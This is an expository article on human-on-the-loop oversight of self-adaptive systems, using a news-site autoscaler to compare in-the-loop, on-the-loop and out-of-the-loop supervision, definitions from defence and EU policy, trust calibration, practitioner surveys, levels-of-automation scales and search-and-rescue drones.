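# Human-on-the-loop oversight of self-adaptive systems

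## Self-adaptive systems and the places a person can take in them

A self-adaptive system changes its own structure, settings or behaviour during operation to keep meeting its goals. For example, a cloud service may start extra servers under heavy traffic, and a robot may rework its mission after a sensor fails. In human-on-the-loop oversight, the system makes such changes without waiting for anyone, while a person supervises it and can step in. A human in the loop instead performs or approves a step, and the system waits for that person. When the human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the system during operation.

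### The managed system and the managing system

Designers make systems adaptive because traffic, faults and even the goals change after launch. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into two parts. The managed system does the work for users, and the managing system monitors and changes it. Each such change is an adaptation.

A news website is a convenient example of a self-adaptive system. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, count Znn.com among the field's pioneering test beds. Znn.com is a simplified news site whose test environment simulates bursts of traffic heavy enough to overload it. In a site like this, the web servers and the database are the managed system. The managing system is an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes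 servers. The autoscaler manages the site's performance, not its content, and readers never deal with it.

Most descriptions of a managing system use a model called MAPE-K, named after its parts: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge. Suppose the site has ten servers and normally receives 800 requests per second in the evening, but then a story spreads and the rate climbs to 1,800.

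The autoscaler monitors the site by reading the request rate, page loading time and number of running servers every thirty seconds. It then analyzes those readings by comparing them with the goals and, if the site is missing one, weighing the options. The owners want pages to load within one second, but pages now take three. The autoscaler could do nothing, switch to lighter pages without pictures, or add servers.

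Planning turns the best option into steps, and the shared knowledge matters most at this stage. It records that a server can handle 100 requests per second and that the owners want no server to carry more than 80. At 1,800 requests per second, the site needs 1,800 / 80 = 22.5 servers, which rounds up to 23, or 13 more than it has. The plan is to start 13 servers, check that each one works, and then send it a share of the traffic. Execution carries out the plan in about two minutes, because a new server takes that long to boot. Monitoring then begins again. When traffic falls at night, the loop will adapt again by going through the same stages to remove servers.

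MAPE-K does not specify how each function works internally. Analysis can be as simple as checking a single threshold, or it can be far more elaborate. For example, Li and colleagues review early studies that use large language models for analysis and planning.

The loop can also do harm while working exactly as its designers intended. Suppose a database fault is slowing every page and no story has spread. Readers press refresh, apps retry, and the request rate climbs to the same 1,800. The readings look like those of a popular story, so the plan is again to add 13 servers. But each new server opens its own connections to a database that already cannot keep up, and the site goes from slow to unreachable. An engineer who looks at the database can see the problem in a minute, but this autoscaler cannot detect it because its knowledge includes no model of the database.

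### One adaptation, three positions

Take the plan to add 13 servers and put an engineer in each of the three positions.

With the engineer in the loop, the autoscaler finishes its plan, requests approval and waits. Ten servers can handle 1,000 requests per second, 800 fewer than are arriving, so if the engineer is at dinner and takes six minutes to answer, 288,000 requests stall or fail. The wait had no benefit if a popular story caused the surge, but it was worthwhile if the database was at fault and the engineer used the time to examine it instead of simply pressing "approve".

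With the engineer on the loop, the autoscaler starts the servers at once and sends a notice. During the two minutes the servers take to boot, the engineer can cancel the change with almost no disruption. After that, the engineer can still remove the servers, but may be repairing a database outage instead of preventing one.

When the engineer is out of the loop, the autoscaler acts on the same schedule and nobody watches it. People still influence it, but only before and after it acts. They set its goals beforehand and may have capped the site at 40 servers, and someone will read the bill afterward.

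| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who waits for whom | The loop waits for the engineer | The loop does not wait; the engineer has to keep up with it | Neither waits |
| What the engineer can stop | Any change, before it starts | A change under way, or its later effects | Nothing during operation |
| Time to act | As long as the engineer takes, at the readers' expense | Two minutes to cancel cleanly; after that, as long as the damage takes to grow | None |
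| What happens if the engineer does not respond | No new servers start | 13 new servers start | 13 new servers start |

The last row probably matters most to a designer. If the engineer is slow or absent, an in-the-loop system holds the adaptation until the engineer approves it, while an on-the-loop system carries it out even if it is harmful. Which is worse depends on the adaptation. Adding a server is easy to undo, but deleting one that holds the only copy of some data is not, and a supervisor who arrives after the deletion is too late to prevent the loss.

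A supervisor's time to intervene also depends mostly on the managed system. The engineer here has two minutes because the servers take that long to boot. If they booted in two seconds, the engineer would have the same screen and "cancel" button but too little time to use them, and would be on the loop only nominally.

Some designs fall near the border between in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight. For example, a managing system can announce a change, wait a minute, and then make the change unless someone objects. This is best treated as an on-the-loop design with a longer window for intervention, because the change can go ahead without a person's approval. Real designs also mix positions, with a person approving one function of the loop and only watching another. Scales of automation describe these mixtures in more detail.

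### From removing operators to asking for supervisors

The field began with the aim of reducing the need for people. In 2003, IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess set out a programme they called autonomic computing, in which computer systems would manage themselves and relieve operators of routine administration. Li and colleagues credit them with the loop's four functions and with the original intention that it run with minimal human intervention. According to Weyns and colleagues, people's only role in this early research was to supply the high-level goals.

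During the 2010s researchers brought people back as participants. Li and colleagues cite 2015 work by Javier Cámara and others for the view that people can considerably improve the loop's decisions. A person might supply information that sensors miss, help choose between options, or guide how a change is carried out. Other researchers pointed out that involving people adds a new source of uncertainty. For example, an autoscaler can have a good estimate of how long a server takes to boot, but a much worse one of how long an engineer takes to answer a message in the evening.

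Weyns and colleagues, drawing on a survey of practitioners, write that people in industrial systems should not take part in adaptation all the time, because they would become a bottleneck. They report that practitioners prefer to supervise. This is partly the researchers' own reading. Twenty participants at a 2022 research symposium drafted the guidelines from coded survey answers, and the survey respondents did not vote on the three positions. Still, the example above supports the reasoning, because the site lost 288,000 requests during six minutes of waiting on a night when the autoscaler was right.

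### What different communities mean by "on the loop"

The phrase has no single definition, and the differences are large enough that one arrangement can pass under one definition and fail under another.

Even researchers on self-adaptive systems use "human-on-the-loop" in different senses. Weyns and colleagues use it for supervision that keeps a system trustworthy and keeps people from relying on it too much or too little. Li and colleagues use it for nearly any useful contact between people and a self-adaptive system, which they divide into learning what users prefer, making the system's workings transparent, and dividing tasks between people and the machine. In this broader sense, work on a program that infers from complaints that readers prefer plain text to slow video counts as human-on-the-loop research, even if nobody supervises the program.

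The military definition is narrower and in one respect more demanding. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first edition of Directive 3000.09, created a category of "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". Operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed. The current edition, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), renames the category "operator-supervised" and keeps the definition nearly word for word. Neither edition's glossary has an entry for "on the loop". Commentators have linked the term to these categories. For example, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) pairs "on the loop" with the operator-supervised category and, roughly, "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous one.

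Two features of the directive carry over to software. First, both editions class a supervised weapon as an autonomous weapon because it can select and engage targets without further input, so having a supervisor does not make the machine less autonomous. Second, the 2012 edition allowed supervised weapons, without special senior approval, for local defence against attacks that are "time-critical" or that try to saturate the defences, so long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. As in the bottleneck argument, the person moves from approving to supervising where approval would take too long.

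The term "in the loop" fits semi-autonomous weapons less closely. These weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, for which an operator performs the most important step, selecting the target, but there may be no supervision after launch. A system can require approval early in a loop without giving anyone the power to stop it later, or provide that power without requiring approval.

Operating rules can also change a person's position without any change to the machine. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. Assessing oversight therefore requires looking at the procedures in force as well as the product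 sheet.

Official American usage is still changing. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the policy's 2023 revision, says that "human in the loop" never appears in US defence policy. The phrase has since entered military doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes targeting principles revised that April. They contrast "human in the loop" systems, where a human initiates actions, with future systems where AI initiates them "with human monitoring", a weaker term than the directive's "intervene and terminate". The directive may also change, since a presidential memorandum of mid-2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

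The European definition also differs in when a person must be able to intervene. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, list three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The web page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the group's wording. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considers neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene "during the design cycle of the system" and monitors it in operation. Read literally, this definition requires the power to intervene at design time but only observation at run time. An engineer who tuned the autoscaler before launch and now watches a dashboard with no "cancel" button would seem to meet it, but would not meet the American definition, which requires the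 ability to stop the machine while it is acting.

From here on, "human-on-the-loop" has its run-time meaning, which is the useful one for overseeing self-adaptive systems. The loop runs without waiting for a person, who supervises it and can intervene. An intervention stops, changes, reverses or replaces an adaptation. The definition also includes the timeliness condition in Directive 3000.09, because a supervisor who can act only after the damage is done cannot meaningfully intervene. Design-time work is at least as important, but it is different work, often done by different people, and a definition that covers both makes it hard to tell whether anyone can stop the system while it is running.

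### Trust and trustworthiness

How closely a person needs to supervise a system depends on how good the system is, and people can misjudge that, so trustworthiness and trust need separate definitions. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the extent to which evidence justifies relying on it for a stated task under stated conditions. Trust is a person's attitude, the extent to which they are willing to rely on the system. Either can change without the other. For example, a polished dashboard may raise trust in an autoscaler without changing the autoscaler itself, and a bug fix makes the autoscaler more trustworthy but doesn't raise trust if nobody hears about it.

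Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Suppose the autoscaler added servers 200 times last year, and all but two of these changes helped, with both harmful ones coming during database faults. An engineer who has watched a long run of good changes may come to trust the autoscaler too much and stop opening the notices. When the next database fault brings a notice, the two minutes pass and the site goes down. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this drop in attention complacency. A second engineer, who was on duty for one of the two bad nights, trusts the autoscaler too little and cancels 40 of the next 100 changes to be safe. If the autoscaler performs as before, about one of those 100 changes is harmful, so at least 39 or so of the cancellations leave readers with a slow site for no benefit. Weyns and colleagues are referring to these two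 failures when they say that supervision should prevent "misuse or disuse" of the automation.

The evidence supports relying on the autoscaler when the database is healthy, but gives good reason to doubt it otherwise. Neither engineer would therefore be wise to adopt a general level of trust, such as 99 per cent. A well-calibrated supervisor lets the autoscaler handle ordinary surges and closely examines any large change that coincides with slow database responses.

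Weyns and colleagues also say that supervision serves to "achieve trustworthiness". It seems able to do this in two ways. A supervisor who catches harmful changes makes the combination of person and software more dependable than the software alone. Supervision can also produce evidence, because an engineer who examines a change and lets it stand has made a judgment that others can record and count. If the engineer never opened the notice about a change, the lack of an objection adds no evidence beyond what the server logs measure.

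## Deciding what human oversight is needed for

Designing oversight starts with writing down what the person is there to do. "An engineer supervises the autoscaler" leaves open whether the owners expect the engineer to catch database faults, notice that the site's goals are out of date, or answer for the bill. Each job requires different information and powers. Li and colleagues write that "purposeful human interaction remains essential", particularly for trustworthiness. A role without a purpose still costs money, and it can mislead managers into thinking that somebody is guarding against a danger.

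### Reasons to involve people

People often know things that the sensors do not measure. Elkhatib and Elhabbash (2021), in *If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?*, give the examples of a self-driving vehicle on a road with patchy markings and an assembly-line controller in a factory whose workers are on strike. Their two-page paper argues for keeping people involved "just enough" and contains no experiments. The same is true on the news site, where an editor may know at five o'clock that a major investigation will appear at eight. The autoscaler will react only when the readers arrive, and its new servers will then need two minutes to boot. The editor could help a great deal without seeing a dashboard, given some way to enter the time and the expected audience.

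Goals and preferences also change. Suppose the owners configured the autoscaler to accept pages without pictures under heavy load. That works for most stories, but not on a night when readers come for a flood map. The autoscaler would then meet its one-second goal while serving pages without the map. Elkhatib and Elhabbash think people should regularly check whether the adaptation goals are still valid. They add that designers tend to focus on performance and reliability, which are easy to measure, and that software cannot yet reason by itself about matters such as ethics and inclusivity.

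A third reason for human oversight is to handle situations the designers did not foresee, such as the database fault that looks like a popular story. Even designers who foresee each action may not foresee the combined effect. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) quotes a practitioner who had seen a series of perfectly acceptable automatic actions lead to an outage worse than the original problem. This reason is the easiest to claim and the hardest to check, because nobody can list unforeseen situations in advance. Designers can make it more specific by stating what the system's knowledge leaves out, which for this autoscaler is the state of the database.

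It is less clear that people are generally better than software at noticing trouble. Elkhatib and Elhabbash say that people are quicker at spotting faults such as overfitting, where a learned model matches its training data too closely and does badly on new data. But they support this with general machine-learning papers from 2012 and 2018, and software has improved a great deal since then. A designer who relies on the claim should test it on their own system.

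Some adaptations need people to carry them out. In one mining operation that Weyns and colleagues describe, an engineer approves the results of a software tool, and the mining and plant teams then act on them. The news site's software can route traffic away from a server with a dead power supply, but a technician has to replace the part. In such cases a person carries out a step of the loop, and the loop has to wait until that step is done.

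People may also have to take responsibility for an outcome. Elkhatib and Elhabbash give the examples of pronouncing a patient dead and deciding that an enemy has attacked. Laws can reserve such decisions for people, whatever the software can do. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with an architect of defence surveillance systems, who said that national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions. In the architect's view, mere supervision is ruled out by this law rather than by the technology. Responsibility is a weak reason for requiring oversight, though, if the person cannot influence the result. An engineer who must sign for every change but cannot refuse one takes the blame without making the site any safer.

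The last reason for human oversight is to establish justified trust. This matters most for a newly installed autoscaler, which has no record on the site until an engineer examines its first changes. One respondent to the industry survey called this "human supervision until confident". The owners can gradually reduce supervision as the record grows, but somebody has to check the autoscaler again when conditions change. For example, a year of good changes is weak evidence of how it will perform after the site moves to a new database.

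### What practitioners report

It is harder to establish how often organisations involve people for these reasons. The most systematic evidence seems to be the survey by Weyns and colleagues, who invited 355 practitioners in 21 countries between November 2020 and July 2022 and received 184 valid responses. The figures on automation and trust come from the 100 respondents who had worked with concrete self-adaptive systems, 76 of whom had spent at least nine years in software engineering.

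Forty-seven respondents described the automation in most of their systems as "mixed", 31 as "semi-automated" and 19 as "fully automated". Of the other three, two had no automation and one wrote "fully-automated till first incident."

People probably stay involved in at least 78 of the 100 cases, but the answer options did not separate approving a change from supervising one. The news site's autoscaler could count as fully automated whether an engineer was on the loop or nobody was watching. Only 15 of the 100 used self-adaptation to deal with changes in business goals, while 78 used it to optimise performance. This suggests that it is still mostly people who revise goals.

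The researchers also asked how practitioners made sure they could trust the systems they built. Ninety-one practitioners gave valid answers, naming 152 techniques in total.

| Technique for ensuring trust | Times named |
|---|---|
| Extensive testing | 58 |
| Runtime monitoring and alerting | 27 |
| Human supervision | 22 |
| Benchmarking | 10 |
| Rigorous design and development | 10 |
| Trust in third-party software | 8 |
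| Continuous testing during operation | 6 |
| Limits on what the system may do | 5 |
| Formal verification | 3 |
| Mitigation strategies, such as automatic rollback | 3 |

Human supervision comes third, well behind testing, and its count may be inflated because the question gave "extensive testing or human supervision" as examples of an answer. This wording may also have raised the count for testing, but it did not mention runtime monitoring. The figure for formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour, is strikingly low given that researchers in the field emphasise the method. Even that figure may be too high, since one of the two answers quoted under that heading refers to "human verification" by a cloud operations team.

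Sixty-five practitioners described 113 problems they would welcome researchers' help with, and trustworthiness came up 20 times, more than any other topic. Their requests included ways to validate algorithms, safety protocols for machine learning and mechanisms for recognising malicious input. People would do most of this work before launch or between incidents, and a supervisor watching a screen could do little of it.

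The survey's researchers recruited through their own professional networks, which they acknowledge could have produced a sample unusually inclined towards self-adaptation. Auto-scaling was the most common type of adaptation, with 33 mentions. Adding a server is easy to undo, so people who run power grids or surgical robots might have placed supervision higher. The answers also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the spread of large language models that followed. *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022) does not provide independent confirmation, because its 113 responses are an earlier batch of the same data.

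The newer evidence is more limited and concerns a related subject, generative AI in software engineering. In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners about its use both as a tool for writing software and as a component of products. Nearly all said a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to supervision, which is still rare. One bank's internal policy required a person in the loop for every AI system. A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles wanted people in the loop at the start, until experience had built confidence.

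In the earlier survey, supervision was one technique among several, and the technology may explain the difference. An interviewee in aviation described an "8 out of 10 correct" problem, where output that is usually right can't be trusted if nobody can tell which two answers are wrong, so people are there to find them. Several interviewees doubted that people could keep doing this, because AI output was growing faster than human capacity to review it.

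Bosch and colleagues did not choose their interviewees to be statistically representative. They used language models to help summarise the interviews, but treated the transcripts as the final authority. The interviews show how some large organisations think about overseeing AI, but provide little direct evidence about overseeing an autoscaler.

### The case against involving people

A major reason to build a self-adaptive system is to avoid the expense of having people manage it. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes human-managed adaptation as time-consuming, costly and laborious. A companion essay, *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), defines a self-adaptive system as one that achieves its goals with minimal or no human intervention. Practitioners largely agree. In the industry survey, they mentioned savings in cost or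 resources 38 times as a benefit, and lighter work for engineers 18 times. One wrote that telecom carriers are "eager to get rid of human factors" to improve their networks, which is a concern about quality as well as cost.

People are also slow, and a rough calculation for the news site shows how much that can matter. Suppose that all 200 of last year's changes answered surges like the one described earlier, and that an engineer approved each of them after six minutes. During the delays to the 198 good changes, 198 × 288,000 requests, or about 57 million, would have stalled or failed. The engineer might have prevented two outages, each of which would have lost about 6.5 million requests an hour at 1,800 requests per second. The approvals would therefore have saved more requests than they disrupted only if the two outages had lasted nearly nine hours in total and the engineer had recognised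 both faults. Real surges vary and many would be smaller, so the number of requests disrupted would probably be lower. But readers would still have faced delays on the 99 per cent of changes that were good, for a benefit that came from only one per cent.

The engineer might not recognise the faults, either. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of the loops in which AI agents write and revise code, cites experimental work in which users of agents that plan before acting trusted plausible-looking plans too readily. A plan to add 13 servers looks plausible when traffic has more than doubled. A person's judgment also varies with stress and training, so an approval step that works on a quiet afternoon may fail during an incident.

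Finally, people cannot keep up with the volume of data. One respondent to the industry survey wrote that there was too much data for people to process and that they became "the bottleneck for throughput". Another wanted systems that could monitor and repair themselves without human intervention.

These are strong objections to putting a person in the path of every change. They apply much less to the editor who announces a big story or the technician who replaces a power supply, because the autoscaler could not do either job, however fast it is. Some organisations also knowingly accept the drawbacks. Bosch and colleagues use the term "unnecessary friction" for controls that exceed what the authority given to the AI requires, and they treat the bank as a partial example. The bank's interviewee acknowledged the friction but regarded it as a deliberate trade for lower risk.

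### Why the SEAMS guidelines prefer supervision

Weyns and colleagues accept the bottleneck argument in their 2022 guidelines, which were drafted at SEAMS, a research symposium on adaptive and self-managing systems. They still make support for humans on the loop a requirement, not just a recommendation. If the news site's engineer supervised changes instead of approving them, the 198 good changes would go ahead at once, which would avoid the 57 million stalled requests. The engineer could still cancel the two bad changes, but would have two minutes to notice each one instead of six to think about it.

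This deals with delay better than with cost or fallibility. The guidelines give a good reason to move people out of the path of routine changes, but their account of how to make supervision work is less complete. Somebody still has to be on duty, and the guidelines do not explain how that person would avoid complacency when only two of 200 notices a year matter.

The guidelines are also narrow in scope. Weyns and colleagues wrote them for researchers who build test beds and other shared research materials, and did not test the preferred role on a running system. They ask researchers to consider users, operators, business owners and customers separately, along with concerns such as added value and return on investment, and this advice is useful well beyond that audience. On the news site, the editor, the owners, the technician and the on-call engineer would each contribute something different,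 and only the engineer needs to watch the autoscaler at work.

Other researchers want people and self-adaptive systems to interact more. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) argues that MAPE-K gives little emphasis to the human side of a system because feedback control aims to remove humans from the loop. It proposes a closer partnership that leaves the machine's autonomy intact. Both this proposal and the SEAMS guideline reject routine approval, but they differ over how much people and machines should communicate when nothing is wrong. The right amount depends on why people are involved. An engineer who only cancels an autoscaler's harmful changes needs little communication with it, while rescue workers who share a search with drones would need a great deal.

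### A test of purpose

A designer can check a proposed role by answering four questions in writing:

1. What can this person know, decide or do that the system cannot? "Provide human oversight" is not an answer, but "check whether the database is failing" is.
2. Which adaptation would turn out differently because of this person? The designer should be able to describe at least one plausible case from start to finish.
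3. Could a sensor, a fixed limit or a better test do the same job for less?
4. What evidence would make the role unnecessary, and what change would make it necessary again?

Suppose an engineer must approve every scaling change. The first question has an answer, but for 198 of last year's 200 changes, the answer to the second is that only the delay would have been different. It would be better to alert the engineer when a large change coincides with slow database responses, and let them cancel the change while the servers boot. The third question raises a doubt about even this role, because software that can detect that coincidence well enough to send an alert may be able to hold the change back by itself. If it can, the owners should keep the engineer only for cases the rule cannot settle, such as a night when a popular story and a database fault occur together.

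Human approval is easier to justify before the system deletes a server that may hold the only copy of some data, because such deletions should be rare, a mistake is permanent, and someone will have to answer for it. Builders of coding agents appear to reason in the same way. In the public collection of loops that *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines, 36 per cent include human approval, concentrated on actions that are destructive, financial, external or in production. This is evidence of where designers place approvals, but not of how often those approvals prevent harm.

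## Setting the level of human involvement

Once a role has a clear purpose, the designer has to decide the level of human involvement, which is how much of a given function of the loop a person performs, approves or supervises. Engineers have used scales to describe this level since the 1970s. The scales are a good starting point, but they leave out some things that matter a great deal in practice.

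### Ten levels for a single decision

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the best-known scale in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Designing Human-in-the-Loop Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gil, Albert and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the scale's ten levels and calls it the most widely used. The table below applies the scale to the news site's plan to add 13 servers.

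| Level | What the computer does | On the news site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision the person has already made | The engineer works out that the site needs 13 servers and tells the software to start them |
| 2 | Helps to list the options | The software lists more servers, lighter pages or no change |
| 3 | Also recommends one option | It recommends 13 servers |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | It presents a finished plan, and the engineer starts the servers or doesn't |
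| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The engineer presses "approve" |
| 6 | Announces its action early enough for the person to stop it | It waits a minute after the notice, then starts the servers |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | A notice follows every change |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | The engineer has to look in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and selects what to report | It reports only changes it classes as unusual |
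| 10 | Selects whether to act and whether to report | The engineer may never hear of the change |

The most important boundary is probably between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 the system can make a change even if the engineer is absent. Levels 1 to 5 therefore put the person in the loop, and level 6 puts the person on the loop. Gil and colleagues group levels 5 to 7 as "collaborative" control, which hides this difference.

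Levels 7 to 9 specify when the software reports a change, but not whether anyone can still undo it. An autoscaler that starts servers at once and sends a notice is literally at level 7, but it is very close to level 6 if the engineer has two minutes to cancel. A designer should therefore record the time left to intervene next to the level number. From level 8 upwards, the person is hard to describe as a supervisor, because they may not learn of a harmful change until readers complain.

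### A separate level for each function

The ten levels describe one decision and barely cover how the computer gathered the information behind it. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. They argued that designers should set a level of automation for each stage. For example, an air traffic control system could collect and analyse radar data automatically but leave the choice of a new route to the controller.

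Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the level of automation for each stage. The designer picks a provisional level and examines how it would affect people's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether they would become complacent or lose skills they no longer practise. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. They were more cautious about automating high-risk decisions than the collection and analysis of information.

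The four stages roughly match monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Monitoring corresponds closely to acquiring information and execution to acting, but analysis and planning fit less well. Analysis, as Li and colleagues define it, includes evaluating the options, much of which Parasuraman and colleagues would count as deciding. Planning includes working out the detailed steps of the chosen option, which is closer to acting.

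If a designer fully automates analysis and asks a person to approve the plans, that person can reject a bad change but has no chance to step in when the system fails to make a needed one. When the analysis finds no need to adapt, the software produces no plan to review. On the night of the flood map, the autoscaler was serving pages without pictures within its one-second goal, so an engineer responsible for approving every plan would have received no request to restore the map.

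The four-stage model has no counterpart to MAPE-K's shared knowledge, where people often have their greatest influence by setting goals and limits, such as the 80 requests per second that each server may carry. The model also describes one pass through a task, while MAPE-K is a loop in which each action changes the next readings. An analysis that an engineer approves at eight o'clock may no longer describe the site once the new servers start. It seems best to set a level for each of MAPE-K's four functions and for the shared knowledge, and to treat whether the system should act at all as a separate decision.

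### Roles and purposes

Researchers have also classified human involvement by what people do, rather than by how much the machine does. In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), Javier Cámara and colleagues describe a person as a sensor, a decision-maker or an effector, meaning someone who carries out a change. On the news site, an editor who enters the publication time of a big story is a sensor, an engineer who chooses between lighter pages and more servers is a decision-maker, and a technician who replaces a power supply is an effector. Gil and colleagues point out that the 2015 study concentrates on effectors and uses a game model to analyse when the system should call on them.

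A person on the loop becomes a decision-maker when they cancel a plan and an effector when they remove the servers by hand. The classification is therefore useful for describing an intervention and for checking that the person has the information or tools to carry it out. None of its roles describes a supervisor who is watching without intervening, which is what a person on the loop does most of the time.

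Li and colleagues divide human-on-the-loop research by purpose into three categories, which require progressively more of the person. In preference acquisition, people are mainly stakeholders whom the system should satisfy. Transparency requires them to understand what the system is doing and why. In collaboration, they correct the system's errors or take on part of the task.

This order reflects how much effort people put in, which may not match how much influence they have. Li and colleagues' robot planner, PlanCollabNL, uses a language model to turn a remark such as "I have back pain today" into higher costs for certain tasks. That one remark may change every later division of work between person and robot, while an engineer who spends a whole evening carefully reading explanations may change nothing despite working much harder.

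The evidence for the order is also weaker than the citations suggest. Li and colleagues link the purposes to "varying levels of human involvement" and cite Barnes 2010, *Human-Robot Interactions in Future Military Operations*, without giving a chapter or page. Michael Barnes and Florian Jentsch edited this collection of more than 400 pages, which grew out of a US Army research programme. Evans's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, in *An Introduction to Human-Robot Interaction in Military Applications*, covers operators' workload and automation that shifts work between soldier and robot, but not the three purposes. Avizzano (2011), in a review with the same title as the book, complained that it considers only unmanned air and ground vehicles, which are very different from a website that learns its readers' tastes.

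The roadmap therefore seems to take from Barnes only the point that involvement comes in degrees. Its introduction credits the three directions to Gil and colleagues, but they are at best a partial match for that group's design principles, which are to complement what the system can do, make it understandable and manage the user's attention. Complementing the system resembles collaboration, and understandability resembles transparency, but managing someone's attention is quite different from learning their preferences. A designer can still use Li and colleagues' purposes as a checklist, but their order is not an established scale.

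### Choosing a level

The choice of level depends mainly on five considerations, which are best taken in order because the early ones can rule out some levels. The designer should apply them to each function separately, and split a function where its adaptations differ. For example, adding a server and deleting one both fall under "execute" but need different levels.

The designer starts by comparing how long the system can wait with how long a person actually takes to respond. The relevant figure is a slow response time, such as one from a bad evening, because an average would hide these delays.

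How late a person can usefully intervene depends on whether the change can be reversed. If an engineer can easily undo it, supervision during or after the change may be enough. If nobody can undo it, the person has to act before it starts, which suggests level 5, or level 6 with enough time for a proper check.

The designer then weighs how much harm a wrong change could do against how much a late one could do. High stakes do not automatically favour human approval, because an ambulance service can lose a patient through delay as well as through error.

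The fourth consideration is whether the person or the software has better information when the decision is made. Software usually has better information about request rates, while an editor has better information about tomorrow's front page. If the person would have only the same readings as the software, their approval would add very little except delay. The designer may be able to improve the person's information, but should do that before assigning the decision.

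Legal duties come last because they set a minimum level of human involvement regardless of the other four considerations. The engineering analysis is still worth doing, because a legally required approver with no time and no information will not protect anyone.

For the news site, adding servers belongs at level 6 or 7, and deleting a server that may hold the only copy of some data at level 5, because waiting until morning to delete it costs only the rent of an idle machine.

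Sometimes the considerations conflict, most awkwardly when a change is irreversible and there is no time to ask a person. Neither approval nor supervision works in that case, and choosing a number on the scale does not help. The designer can forbid the change, have someone authorise it in advance for stated conditions, or find a reversible first step. For example, the autoscaler could take the server out of service immediately but keep its disk until an engineer has checked it.

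The level can also vary from case to case. *Digital Twin AI* (2026) surveys digital twins, software models that stay linked to a physical object such as a factory machine. It describes frameworks in which people step in when uncertainty or risk exceeds a set threshold. In these frameworks, a twin at an intermediate level of autonomy recommends an action and carries it out after approval. Owners may also raise or lower levels over months as evidence accumulates, but that decision is separate from choosing the initial levels.

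### Emergency-response drones

Searching for a drowning person is a harder case because both errors and delays can kill. Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024) describe Drone Response, their system for such missions, in *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*. Several drones search with onboard cameras and image-recognition software, while people on the ground follow them on screens and can take over with handheld radio controllers. Each drone runs its own MAPE-K loop, and a wider loop connects the drones, the ground station and the people.

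The researchers call their extended model MAPE-K-HMT, where HMT stands for human-machine teaming, a design approach in which people and capable machines work as partners. The model adds something to every part of the loop:

- Monitoring collects data about people as well as drones, including their instructions, their workload and how quickly they answer.
- Analysis draws on people's observations. The screens have to refresh continuously and show past actions, because a person who studies a still picture of the mission soon acts on stale data.
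- Planning allows people to change the mission or take manual control. The system can also plan changes to its own alerts, for example by sending fewer of them when operators' replies slow down.
- Execution includes actions by both sides, sometimes closely coordinated and sometimes separate.
- The shared knowledge holds models of the interaction. These models distinguish a request that needs an answer from a display that does not.

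The additions serve eight "teaming factors" taken from earlier work by McDermott and others. People should be able to observe the machine's progress, predict its plans, redirect it, trust it to the right degree and share its understanding of the mission. The machine should direct attention to urgent problems, and both sides should be able to explore solutions and adapt. Cleland-Huang and colleagues apply several of these factors in both directions, so that the drones also receive information about the operator.

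For example, a drone detects poor visibility in fog and flies lower and slower without waiting for permission. It sends the operator a message explaining the change. The operator knows that a storm is coming and that the search must finish soon, so they override only part of the adaptation, telling the drone to resume its original speed but stay at the lower altitude.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues do not assign numbers from the ten-level scale. Applying the five considerations to their missions gives something like the following.

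| Function | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor: collect position, battery and video data | Automatic, and people can add information | The data arrive too fast for a person, but a witness may have described the victim's clothes |
| Analyse: a clear sighting of a person | 7: the drone starts tracking and reports | The victim may drift out of view, and a false sighting costs only a short detour |
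| Analyse: a doubtful sighting | 5, with a time limit: the operator confirms or rejects | The operator may judge the video better, but a long wait could cost a life |
| Plan: fly lower and slower in fog | 7: the drone acts, and the operator can change the plan | There is little time, the change is easy to reverse, and the operator may know the forecast |
| Execute: carry a flotation device towards the victim | 6: the drone announces the flight, and the operator can cancel | An early start saves time, and the drone can turn back |
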